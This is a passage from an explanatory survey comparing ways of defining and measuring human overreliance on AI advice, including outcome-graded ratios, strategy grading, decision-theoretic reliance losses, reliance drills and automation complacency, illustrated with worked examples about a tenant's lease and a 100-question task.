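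The disclaimer significantly improved the appropriate reliance ratio (p = 0.04), but this is weak evidence in its favour. It was the only significant result among twelve comparisons of this ratio with the plain-advice group across both tasks, and one such result would not be surprising even if none of the interventions worked.

These RSR figures are also not comparable with the earlier ones, because Bo and colleagues changed what counts as overreliance. The hotel experiment had only two possible verdicts, so if the participant and the AI were both wrong, they agreed. An LSAT question has five options, so a participant can choose B and then switch to C on the AI's advice when the right answer is D. Schemmer and colleagues' formulas leave out this case, but Bo and colleagues count it as overreliance. They reason that the advice did not improve the answer, and that the participant would have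 learned more by working through the question.

Both choices are defensible. The participant who switches from B to C is relying on the AI, so the main reason for leaving out cases of agreement doesn't apply. But the participant's first answer was already wrong, so the AI didn't make the result worse. The choice matters a great deal for these questions, because participants were right only 36% of the time on their first attempt, and on about 38% of attempts neither they nor the AI had the right answer. Most of the wrong advice must therefore have gone to people who were already wrong, and Schemmer and colleagues' version of RSR would have excluded all of those cases.

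Reliance was also hard to classify in the jar task, because people often move part of the way towards a suggested number. Bo and colleagues classified it by the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the suggestion, and tried three thresholds. They treated advice as good if following it would bring the estimate closer to the true number, even if the advice itself was wrong. For the same set of estimates from participants who saw plain advice, the rate of overreliance was 85% if any noticeable movement towards bad advice counted, 61% if people had to move more than halfway, and 32% if they had to adopt the number almost entirely.

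### Uptake, and a rival set of names

Researchers have taken up the ratios quickly. Schemmer and colleagues published RAIR and RSR only in 2023, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments from 2018 onwards, found that 10 used them. Another 10 used the usual definition, which the review calls the traditional view. The review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the ratios are probably less common in research on reliance as a whole.

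The terms are still unsettled, even within the same review. In the main text, Raees and Papangelis describe overreliance as accepting incorrect advice. In an appendix, they define it as the number of right answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by the number of cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. In the 100-question example, the person gave up a right answer in 6 of the 40 disagreements, so overreliance is 15%. The same person's overreliance is therefore 80%, 60% or 15%, depending on the definition. The last figure is low largely because the AI was right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, and this definition counts overreliance only when the AI is wrong.

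The remaining two experiments took what the review calls the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is concerned with how far a technology sways people's decisions, for better or worse, and gives a name to all eight combinations:

| First answer, AI's answer, final answer | Traditional view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Beneficial reliance |
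| Right, right, wrong | Underreliance | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Overreliance | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong, right, wrong | Underreliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
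| Right, wrong, wrong | Overreliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

The dominance view allows for "beneficial over-reliance," which would be a contradiction under any definition discussed so far. In this view, "over-reliance" means only that the AI's answer has replaced the person's own, which is beneficial when the AI is right. Schemmer and colleagues call this beneficial case "correct AI reliance," but a reader who saw "over-reliance" without its definition would probably take it for a fault.

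Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, apply this approach to medicine. Cabitza is among the authors. They object that RAIR and RSR use only some of the cases, which makes them harder to interpret and statistically less certain. Their own measure of "automation bias" compares the odds of detrimental over-reliance with the odds of beneficial self-reliance, among all *N* cases. For the example, where those two numbers are 6 and 4, it comes to

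(6 / 94) × (96 / 4) ≈ 1.53

A value above 1 means that the person gave up right answers more often than they kept them when the AI was wrong.

The objection is less persuasive than it looks because both measures depend on what the person did in the same 10 cases, so the odds ratio should be about as uncertain as RSR. Dividing 6 by 4 gives 1.5, and an RSR of 0.40 implies the same ratio, 0.60 to 0.40. The other 90 questions appear in the odds ratio formula but hardly affect the result.

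One advantage of the dominance view is that it keeps shared mistakes in the record. Campagner and colleagues associate these mistakes with "automation complacency", but the answers alone can't show that a person was complacent. Someone who worked hard on a question, got it wrong and then saw the AI agree would have the same three wrong answers.

Their measures also show when people rely too little on AI. The four medical studies they analysed involved 330 practitioners and more than 15,000 decisions. Their measure of "self-anchoring bias" compares how often people keep a wrong answer despite correct advice with how often they switch to the right one. It was 6.94 for decisions about MRI scans, which means the clinicians rejected help they needed far more often than they took it. For the person in the example, it is about 0.20.

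Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, point out that the two approaches had produced different findings about explanations. Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations helped people accept correct advice. Cabitza's group reanalysed four of its earlier studies and found that explanations led people to abandon right answers for wrong ones. Since the two sets of measures contain much the same information, the disagreement probably comes from the tasks, the participants or the explanations. In their own experiment with 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that any style of explanation improved reliance. Participants relied more on wrong recommendations when the explanations included examples, even though these explanations seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

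### When nobody has the right answer

The ratios are least informative about the people who may need the most protection. A novice is often wrong before the AI gives any advice, and if the AI is wrong too, the ratios usually exclude the case. Suppose an AI gives a novice 20 wrong answers. The novice initially answered 2 of these questions correctly and keeps those answers, but shares the AI's mistake on the other 18. The novice's RSR is 1.0, even though 90% of the AI's errors have become the novice's final answers.

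Schemmer and colleagues could fairly reply that the AI caused none of those 18 mistakes, and that a measure of how much advice harms people's judgement should exclude cases where they were already wrong before the advice. This reply works less well when the person's job is to catch the AI's errors. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) draws a related distinction between how people used the AI, which RAIR and RSR describe, and whether the task still succeeds when the AI is wrong. For the novice, it succeeds 2 times out of 20.

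Researchers could still report these cases alongside the two ratios by counting how many of the AI's errors occurred when the person's initial answer was also wrong. This would be especially useful when participants are not experts, and Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices. It would also help when there are more than two possible answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) used Schemmer and colleagues' formulas unchanged in a study where lay participants chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue, before and after seeing AI advice. If a patient has dengue, a participant can switch from a cold to influenza on the AI's advice without affecting either ratio.

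### Asking for a first answer

The ratios also require people to answer before they see any advice, which is not how most people use an assistant. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first leaves people mentally prepared and can anchor them to their initial answer, and they suspect that it contributed to the low RAIR in their own experiment. They also cite work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) suggesting that answering first may reduce overreliance.

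Bo and colleagues defend requiring participants to answer before they see the advice. They had in mind someone like a student who attempts a problem before consulting ChatGPT, and they argue that crowdworkers who see the advice immediately have so little reason to engage with the task that their overreliance is artificially high. But they also expect many people to skip the independent attempt as language models become more common. If so, experiments that require a first answer will tend to underestimate how much those people overrely.

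Payment can also distort the results. Bo and colleagues offered one bonus for a correct first answer and another for a correct final answer, and they note that some participants may have given two different answers to improve their chances of earning at least one bonus. A switch made for this reason would be mistaken for reliance on the AI.

As one way to do without the first answer, Schemmer and colleagues suggest collecting answers from people who work without AI and using them to build a model that predicts what a given participant would have said. The participant could then see the advice straight away. But RSR would rest on a prediction rather than the participant's own first answer, and for an unusual question, such as the one about the tenant's lease, there may be no earlier answers to learn from.

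### Longer tasks and open questions

Even when people give a first answer, the ratios assume a single decision. Raees and Papangelis found that research mostly measures one-off interactions. They mention some studies in which people look at more information in intermediate steps before deciding, and call for work on "progressive reliance", which develops as people keep using a system.

One could apply the ratios separately to each step, but steps are rarely independent. Suppose the tenant knows that notice must be in a signed letter, accepts the assistant's claim that an email will do, and then asks for a draft. The assistant writes an email, and the tenant sends it. The first acceptance is clearly overreliance. By the second step, however, the tenant believes that an email is right and so agrees with the assistant, which means the ratios don't count this step even though it is the one that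 causes the harm. Comparing the assistant's output at each step with the tenant's original answer would fix this, but then a single change of mind could count several times.

Finally, calculating the ratios, like applying the usual definition, requires knowing which answers are right. The ratios require slightly more, because the researcher has to grade the person's first answer as well as the AI's.

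The jar experiment shows that judging advice doesn't always require an exact right answer, as long as one answer is better than another. Bo and colleagues suggest extending their measures to similar tasks, such as checking whether a program compiles or whether a travel plan meets its requirements. Ibrahim and colleagues go further and describe correct AI reliance as relying on advice that is "desirable or helpful". For the tenant's email to the landlord, a researcher could ask the tenant to write a draft first, then have several landlords compare it with the assistant's version without knowing which was which. If they preferred the tenant's draft but the tenant had sent the assistant's, that would be overreliance in much the same sense. If the landlords disagreed, the researcher would have no clear way to score the tenant's choice.

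## Overreliance as following the AI when it is not expected to do better

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) define overreliance as following an AI system when it is not expected to do better than the person. Following a wrong answer is therefore not always overreliance, because it may have been the best choice available at the time. They call the usual approach outcome-graded, because it judges reliance by whether the advice proved correct. RAIR and RSR are outcome-graded measures, since they sort cases by which answers were right.

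### Hindsight and chance

Fok and Weld have two objections to outcome grading. One is that nobody can apply it until the result is known. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the patient then had an unlucky outcome. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People decide whether to rely on advice before they know whether it is right.
2. Whether that decision was appropriate depends only on what they could have known when they made it.
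3. Outcome grading depends on something they could learn only afterwards.
4. Outcome grading therefore doesn't measure whether the decision was appropriate.

Fok and Weld do not state the second premise, but their argument depends on it. A company counting how many AI errors reach its customers can reject that premise, because it wants to measure errors, not judge anyone's conduct. Needing hindsight is not a practical problem in an experiment either, because the researcher knows the correct answers from the start. The doctor example also concerns a slightly different subject, the result for the user. A patient can do badly after excellent advice, whereas outcome grading depends on whether the advice itself was correct.

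Another objection to judging reliance by outcomes is that identical decisions can be graded differently. Two people apply for bank loans with identical details, and the bank approves both because an AI system predicts that neither is likely to default. One repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, the bank relied appropriately on the AI in the first case and overrelied in the second, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

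Cases 1 and 3 of the lease example differ only in the hidden amendment, yet under the usual definition only the tenant in case 3 overrelied.

Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of an answer, following the AI seems clearly correct. Over 100,000 decisions, the person would make about 40,000 mistakes alone, and the AI would make about one. Under outcome grading, accepting that one wrong answer still counts as overreliance, and a researcher who measured the share of AI errors the person accepted would report 100%. The example is persuasive partly because the numbers are extreme. If the AI were right 65% of the time, the person would have much more reason to consider the particular question before deferring.

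### Grading the strategy

Fok and Weld propose an alternative, strategy-graded reliance, in which a person relies appropriately if they accept the AI's recommendation when the AI is expected to outperform them and reject it otherwise. Accepting the recommendation when the AI is not expected to do better is overreliance, even if the answer turns out to be right.

IBM's standard also concerns likelihood, since it applies to "likely incorrect" output, but Bagehorn and colleagues don't compare the AI with the user. Suppose an assistant gets 30% of hard questions right and the user gets 10%. Each of the assistant's answers is likely incorrect, so accepting one is overreliance in IBM's sense, but under strategy grading the user should accept it. If the assistant gets 70% right and the user 95%, accepting an answer is overreliance under strategy grading but not in IBM's sense.

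An expectation has to rest on some information, and Fok and Weld list four possibilities:

| Basis of the expectation | How a person might use it |
|---|---|
| Past performance | The AI has been right more often than the person, so the person always defers to it. |
| Past performance and details of the case | An experienced photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow, where it often errs. |
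| Past performance and the AI's recommendation | A user knows that the AI rarely gives false positives, so accepts its positive results and checks only the negative ones. |
| Past performance and the AI's explanation | A user checks the explanation to see whether the answer is right. |

Someone who always defers to the AI can never be more accurate than it is. The other kinds of information at least make it possible for the person and the AI together to be more accurate than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

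Fok and Weld doubt that explanations often help with this, because most of them don't let people check the answer. An AI can show that a maze has a way out by drawing the path, which a person can quickly follow. When an AI classifies a film review as positive, it can highlight the words that most influenced the classification, but those words may be a poor guide to the whole review. Of the 29 experimental tasks in Fok and Weld's table, explanations allowed people to check answers in five. Those were also the five in which explanations clearly produced complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Teams in three other tasks achieved this too, but they did so without explanations as well.

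Whether an act counts as overreliance can therefore depend on what the expectation is based on. Leaving a camera on automatic in the snow is appropriate if the photographer's expectation is based only on the camera's excellent record, but it is overreliance if the expectation also accounts for the snow, which is a good reason not to use the automatic setting.

### The tenant's alternative

For the lease cases, strategy grading also requires an estimate of how accurate the tenant could be without the assistant. Suppose the assistant gives the right notice period for 95% of leases. A tenant who guesses might be right 40% of the time, while one who reads the clause might be right 99%.

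Fok and Weld refer to the person's expected performance without saying how much effort it assumes. The tenants in cases 2 and 4 checked nothing. Both relied appropriately if the AI is compared with their guessing, even though the tenant in case 4 got a wrong answer, but both overrelied if it is compared with their reading the clause, even though the tenant in case 2 got a right one. The missing detail matters more for the tenants than for people in experiments, who usually have nothing to look up.

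One way to settle it is to weigh the effort of reading the clause against the expected benefit. Reading it raises the chance of a right answer by four percentage points. If a mistake would cost the tenant £1,000 in extra rent, reading saves about £40 on average, which easily justifies a minute's work. By this measure, the tenants in cases 2 and 4 should have read the lease. For a low-stakes question, such as which day the bins go out, they could reasonably have relied on the assistant's answer.

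In cases 1 and 3, the tenant read the clause and it matched the assistant's answer, so they had no better answer of their own. Neither tenant overrelied under strategy grading, but their verdicts differ under the usual definition.

### Avery, Blake and partly correct answers

Fok and Weld use another example to show that good reliance doesn't guarantee good results. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them tell perfectly when it is right. They accept its answer in those cases and otherwise work the answer out themselves:

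Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

Avery and Blake both have nearly perfect outcome-graded reliance, but Avery finishes 27 percentage points ahead. Fok and Weld present this as a shortcoming of outcome grading. However, strategy grading doesn't distinguish them either, because each follows the AI exactly when it can be expected to do better. The gap comes from how well they classify images without the AI. The example better supports Fok and Weld's other suggestion, that researchers might drop the term "appropriate reliance" and measure overall performance instead.

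Passi and colleagues adopted strategy grading in their 2024 report for Microsoft to deal with partly correct outputs, which are common in generative AI. They say that Fok and Weld address this problem, but Fok and Weld's objections are about hindsight and chance, and would apply even if every output were wholly right or wholly wrong, as the loan predictions are.

Strategy grading can be extended to partly correct outputs if someone scores their quality, because one can then compare the AI's expected score with the user's. Some evidence suggests that the AI's score can be forecast. Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, predicted quality scores for individual pieces of AI writing across 11 datasets, using only the request and the output. As few as 16 scored examples were enough for effective predictions. The comparison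 also requires a forecast of the user's score, and a user who has never drafted a notice to a landlord has no record to base it on.

### Measuring overreliance against a rational decision-maker

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives researchers a way to calculate how good a person's strategy for relying on AI is. It starts from an apparent conflict in earlier results. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the AI more. But when researchers sort the same decisions by correctness, the main source of loss appears to be accepting wrong advice, which the researchers call overreliance.

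The framework treats a decision as a choice between two answers, the person's own and the AI's. Like RAIR and RSR, its measure of reliance covers only the cases where the two differ:

reliance level = probability of choosing the AI's answer, given that it differs from the person's own

Guo and colleagues compare a person's reliance level with that of an imaginary rational decision-maker. The rational decision-maker sees the question, the person's answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and chooses the one with the higher expected payoff. The payoff is whatever the experiment rewards, such as one point per correct answer. People overrely if their reliance level is higher than the rational decision-maker's and underrely if it is lower.

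A reliance level can be right even if the person follows the AI on the wrong questions, so Guo and colleagues divide the lost payoff into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rm) / (R − R0)

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / (R − R0)

Here B is the person's actual score and R is the rational decision-maker's expected score. Rm is the expected score of someone who follows the AI as often as the person did but chooses the best occasions to do so. R0 is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

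In the 100-question example from the discussion of RAIR and RSR, the person and the AI disagreed on 40 questions and were both right on another 50. The person followed the AI in 30 of the disagreements and finished with 78 right answers. Suppose that 30 of the disagreements were about history, where the AI was right 27 times, and 10 were about local sport, where it was right 3 times. The rational decision-maker knows these rates but not which answers are right. Following the AI on history and the person on sport gives 27 + 7 right answers, or 84 including the 50 that both got right. Always following the AI gives 80, so R − R0 is 4.

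The table compares this person with a second one, who gave the same first answers but followed the AI in 35 of the disagreements and got 79 right in the end. At that level of reliance, the best strategy is to follow the AI on all the history questions and five of the sport questions, which gives an expected score of 82.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 75% | 87.5% |
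| Rational decision-maker's reliance level | 75% | 75% |
| Actual score (B) | 78 | 79 |
| Best expected score at that reliance level (Rm) | 84 | 82 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The first person does not overrely by this definition, although the same answers gave a rate of 80% on the usual definition and 60% on Schemmer and colleagues'. This person's loss comes entirely from following the AI on the wrong questions. The second person overrelies but gets a slightly better score.

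Someone who knew every answer in advance would have chosen correctly in all 40 disagreements and finished with 90. The standard is 84 because topic is the only clue in this example, and someone who knew only the topic could not have foreseen the other six mistakes. This is how the framework deals with the problem of the two identical loan applications.

Reliance loss also depends on how much the choice between the person and the AI affects performance. If the two are equally bad at a task, always following the AI does not worsen performance, so the reliance loss is zero however far the person's reliance level is from the ideal.

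Luck is harder to remove in practice when every question is a different piece of text, because no question occurs often enough to show how likely the AI is to be right on it. Guo and colleagues' main calculations treat the recorded results as the true probabilities, so the rational decision-maker in effect has the benefit of hindsight about each case. They acknowledge that this sets the standard too high, and they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which sets it too low. Their conclusions held in both analyses.

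### Earlier experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), in which people received advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI than either did alone, but adding explanations of the AI's advice brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right, so overreliance seemed a natural reason for the lack of further improvement.

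Guo and colleagues analysed the part of the experiment that used LSAT questions, comparing advice without explanations to three ways of explaining the AI's most likely answers. In every group, participants relied on the AI more than the rational decision-maker did, but this lowered their payoff very little. Most of the lost payoff came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. Persuading participants to trust the AI less would therefore have gained them little unless it also helped them recognise which answers to reject.

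The second reanalysis covers Lai and Tan (2018), *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, which asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with varying amounts of help from an AI. As the AI gave more help, people performed better and accepted its predictions more often. Guo and colleagues found that always following the AI would have beaten every group. Even the rational decision-maker could do only slightly better, because the participants' own judgements added so little. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to finding complementary performance.

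Participants who saw the AI's accuracy did better than those who saw a heatmap of the influential words in each review. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but the accuracy group had a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that knowing the accuracy helped people distinguish cases where the AI was better from cases where they were better themselves. This is a little surprising, since people can't tell from one overall figure which reviews the AI gets wrong. They may have combined the figure with their own confidence and overruled the AI only when they felt very sure.

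Discrimination loss can also fall simply because people defer to the AI more. Someone who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss, because they never choose when to follow it. Guo and colleagues accept that attempts to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

They also reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2021) in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Answering before seeing the AI's prediction brought people closer to the right reliance level but slightly increased their discrimination loss.

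*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar split in a more recent experiment. It compared four ways of presenting AI advice, from a single overall recommendation to one with explanations and separate advice for each type of input. The share of decisions with appropriate reliance, graded by correctness, rose from 61.8% with the simplest version to 66.9% with the fullest. But participants were more willing to follow the AI and no better at telling right advice from wrong. When an AI is right more often than not, being more willing to follow it is enough to raise such a score.

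Raees and Papangelis say that people who accept every suggestion from a more accurate system may perform better but are "merely complying" with it, which they don't consider appropriate reliance. Under strategy grading, however, people should comply if they can't tell where the AI will fail. The disagreement is partly about the person's role. A person who can't spot the AI's errors should defer to it if the job is to get as many answers right as possible, but contributes nothing if the job is to oversee the AI. Fok and Weld themselves call it naive to describe blind trust as meaningful oversight.

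Eckhardt and colleagues call Guo and colleagues' definition theoretically sound but note that it might not reflect what researchers have meant by reliance.

### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, also compare the AI with the unaided person. In their definition, people are over-reliant when they try to follow AI advice on a problem they would solve more effectively alone or, in the paper's other wording, when they "trust AI's inferior performance". An organisation has to decide what "effectively" means, because a quick answer that is roughly right may be better than a slow, exact one.

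This definition is close to strategy grading, but it compares the advice actually given with the answer the person would have reached, rather than how well the AI and the person are expected to do. It is also broader than Schemmer and colleagues' definition, because advice can be worse than someone's own answer even when neither is simply right or wrong.

To detect over-reliance, Hunter and colleagues propose that organisations secretly put mistakes into an AI's output and see whether users notice, much as companies test their staff with fake scam emails. In one example, a language model usually gave the right diagnosis, atrial septal defect, for a patient with an unusual heart sound. When prompted to mislead the user, it produced an argument for aortic stenosis instead, and a medical student who accepted that answer would fail the test.

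A student who fails the drill doesn't necessarily meet the definition, because they might have got the diagnosis wrong without the AI too. Hunter and colleagues allow for this by calling such users "potentially" over-reliant. They also point out that experienced doctors are held to a high standard without AI, so any harmful mistake probably falls below it. They outline a trial with about 150 medical students, in which researchers would look for questions that more students answer correctly without AI than with it. That would fit the definition better, though only for groups of students rather than individuals.

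Drills are even less suited to detecting overreliance in this sense. Hunter and colleagues imagine a hospital that plants a mistake in one of every thousand emails an assistant drafts for doctors. A doctor might have good reason to expect the assistant's drafts to be more accurate than emails they would write in a hurry. The drill secretly replaces the usual output with something worse, so a doctor who misses the mistake has not necessarily misjudged the assistant. The hospital may still want the results, because they show whether anyone is reading the emails.

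### Whose expectation counts

The phrase "expected to outperform" doesn't specify whose expectation counts. Suppose a user believes an assistant is right 99% of the time on tax questions, when it is actually right 50% of the time and the user is right 80% of the time. Following the assistant is appropriate given the user's expectation, but someone who had seen the assistant's record would call it overreliance.

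If overreliance depended only on the user's expectation, people who overestimate the AI could hardly ever overrely on it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tend to overestimate AI systems relative to themselves, and that they expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against it. Fok and Weld warn that team performance may drop if people estimate their relative accuracy badly.

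Using an informed observer's expectation avoids this but can be unfair to the user, who may have had no access to the record. It also counts some careless reliance as appropriate, such as that of a tenant who accepts everything an assistant produces without ever considering how reliable it is, as long as the observer would have expected the assistant to do better.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) offer a standard between the two. They judge people against the best decision an ideal reasoner could make from the same information. By this standard, taking an umbrella because rain is forecast isn't a mistake if it stays dry, but ignoring the forecast is a mistake if the person knew how bad getting wet would be for them.

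This definition is hard to apply in experiments because participants need to know how their decisions will be scored and enough about the AI to work out when following it would help. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. In the other 29, apparent overreliance might have been a sensible response to not knowing how good the AI was.

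In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel experiment, participants didn't know that the AI was wrong half the time. A participant who assumed it was usually right would have followed it too often by the standard of an observer who knew the error rate, but had no reason to assume that rate was exactly one half.

Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker is closer to the informed observer, because it knows how often the AI is right in each kind of case. Comparing people with this standard is useful for measuring how much better they could do, but it is a less reliable basis for criticising them unless they had the same information. Hullman and Hartline worked on both papers, and the two standards are compatible if experimenters give participants the information the rational decision-maker is assumed to have.

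### Predicting a general-purpose assistant

Even a well-informed observer needs past cases to predict the next one. A bank's loan system has a fairly clear record because it has made the same kind of prediction thousands of times. The tenant's assistant might be right on 95% of questions about leases, 85% of those about leases with amendments and 99% of requests for a single number from a document. The tenant's question belongs to all three groups, so the expected accuracy depends on which group the observer uses. Narrower groups are more relevant but contain fewer cases, and the tenant may not know that there is an amendment.

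Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, point out that general-purpose models have no fixed set of tasks on which to measure them. People decide what to ask, partly based on what they have seen a model do. Someone who sees a model solve multivariable calculus problems may well trust it with easier, single-variable ones. That would be sensible with a human mathematician, but a language model might fail at them. The user would then get worse results than with a weaker model that can only do arithmetic, because they would not have trusted the weaker model with calculus.

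Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to another question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 examples across 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the response did not change people's expectations, but the changes that did occur followed patterns a computer could predict. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because a few good answers had made people overconfident.

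*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites work by Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people expect language models to struggle with the same things humans do. Whether these users overrelied depends on whose evidence the standard uses. The users applied a rule that works well for judging people, and they may have had no better evidence about the model. An observer with the test results would still have told them not to follow the model.

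A published average is an imperfect substitute for this kind of knowledge. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with pylons at uneven distances. Suppose half the gaps are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the average gap they experience is

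0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A person who can tolerate gaps of up to 6 metres would accept the bridge if they judged it by the engineer's average, but reject it if they used the walker's. Similarly, users may run into a model's weak spots more often than they would expect from its average score. This argument is theoretical and assumes that requests are spread evenly across all possible tasks. If people mostly ask about common subjects that the model handles well, their experience could be better than the average.

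Gans also shows why improving a model doesn't remove the difficulty. With twice as many pylons, the gaps shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. Knowing where the pylons are would help more, since users could keep to the safe parts. They can learn this from experience, but slowly when there are many kinds of task and reliability varies sharply between them. A product could speed this up by displaying quality forecasts like those of Hsu and colleagues. The user and the informed observer would then have much the same expectation, so it would matter less whose expectation the definition used.

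### Single acceptances

Guo and colleagues' definition is also limited because it measures how often someone follows an AI across many disagreements, not whether following it in any one of them was overreliance. In the 100-question example, the first person could have followed the AI on a question about local sport, where it was right only 3 times in 10. By Fok and Weld's definition, this was overreliance. Guo and colleagues would include the resulting drop in performance in the discrimination loss, but the person's reliance level would still be exactly right, because following the AI too often on sport and too rarely on history can cancel out.

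That may be acceptable to someone designing an assistant used by thousands of people, because the two kinds of loss suggest different remedies. The definition is less useful to a law firm deciding whether one lawyer relied too much on an assistant in one court filing, because a reliance level calculated from a single disagreement can only be 0% or 100%. The firm could ask what the rational decision-maker would have done with that filing, but it would first have to decide how much that decision-maker knew about the assistant and whether they would have looked up the cases.

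## Overreliance as acceptance without good grounds, whatever the outcome

On this view, overreliance is unwarranted acceptance, which means accepting an output without grounds good enough for the task, whether or not the output is correct. Accepting an output on good grounds is not overreliance, even if the output is wrong. To find out whether a lawyer relied too much on an assistant in one filing, a law firm can ask what the lawyer did before signing it. If the lawyer cited twelve cases without looking up any of them, many people would call that overreliance even if all twelve turned out to be real.

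This definition reverses the usual verdicts on the two disputed lease cases. The tenant in case 2 got a right answer but checked nothing, so they overrelied unless they had some other good reason to believe the assistant. The tenant in case 3 read the clause and could not have seen the amendment, so they did not overrely.

The best argument for the definition comes from comparing cases 2 and 4. Both tenants asked the same question and acted on the reply without opening the lease or checking it any other way. Only the number in the reply differed. If the tenant in case 4 overrelied, it is hard to say what the tenant in case 2 did better. Under strategy-graded reliance, the outcome doesn't matter either, but the test is whether the AI was expected to do better than the person, which can be true even if the person never thought about it.

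### Missing a failure and monitoring too little

Researchers on automation reached a similar position in a debate about complacency, their word for watching a machine less closely than one should. Experimenters had often inferred complacency from missed failures. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that an operator with several instruments can't watch them all at once. The best strategy is to divide attention according to how often each instrument is likely to need checking and how serious a missed problem would be. Even an operator who does this perfectly will be looking elsewhere when some failures occur. To establish complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator checked the machine less often than an optimal observer would.

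Suppose an optimal operator with plenty of other work would check a pump every ten minutes, and a fault shows on the display for two minutes before the pump shuts down. This operator will catch about one fault in five. Anyone who judged them by missed faults would blame them for the other four, although they checked as often as they should. A colleague who checks only every twenty minutes will still catch one fault in ten, and will seem vigilant whenever they do.

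Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, described complacency as monitoring an automated system less often than some standard or optimal rate, with an observable effect on performance. The first part matches Moray and Inagaki's argument, but the second makes complacency depend on the outcome, so an operator who hardly looks at a machine that never fails has not been complacent. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention, a situation in which even an optimal observer would have to neglect something.

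Judging people's behaviour against an explicit standard can change the conclusion. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* measured how efficiently participants in an earlier flight simulation experiment divided their attention among several tasks, one of them automated. Participants with constantly reliable automation had monitored it poorly, apparently because they were complacent. By this measure, their monitoring was indeed less efficient than it could have been, but it became more efficient over time, which does not fit complacency. The model's optimal strategy was also the same however reliable the automation was, which is surprising if one expects more reliable automation to need less monitoring.

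Users of an assistant come closest to monitoring it when they check a sample of its answers. A clerk who has an assistant summarise 200 routine letters, and compares 20 of the summaries with the originals, may be making the best use of the time available. The clerk will probably miss some errors in the other 180, but no single unchecked summary shows overreliance. That depends on whether 20 was enough to check. The tenant asks only one question, so they can't defend the unchecked answer as part of a sensible sampling plan.

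### Warranted trust

A sampling standard sets how much to check, but people also accept answers because they trust the source. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) proposes conditions under which such trust is warranted. In this account, people who trust an AI system believe it will keep to some "contract", such as giving correct answers, and accept the risk that it won't. The system is trustworthy if it can keep to the contract, and trust is warranted only if this trustworthiness causes it. One way to test this is to imagine making the system worse at the task and ask whether the person would then trust it less.

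The tenant in case 2 might trust the assistant because it writes fluently and sounds confident. If a new version got notice periods wrong in equally fluent prose, the tenant would trust it just as much. Their trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the current version always answers their lease questions correctly. If the tenant had compared its answers with a dozen leases, their trust would be warranted, because a worse assistant would have failed some of those comparisons.

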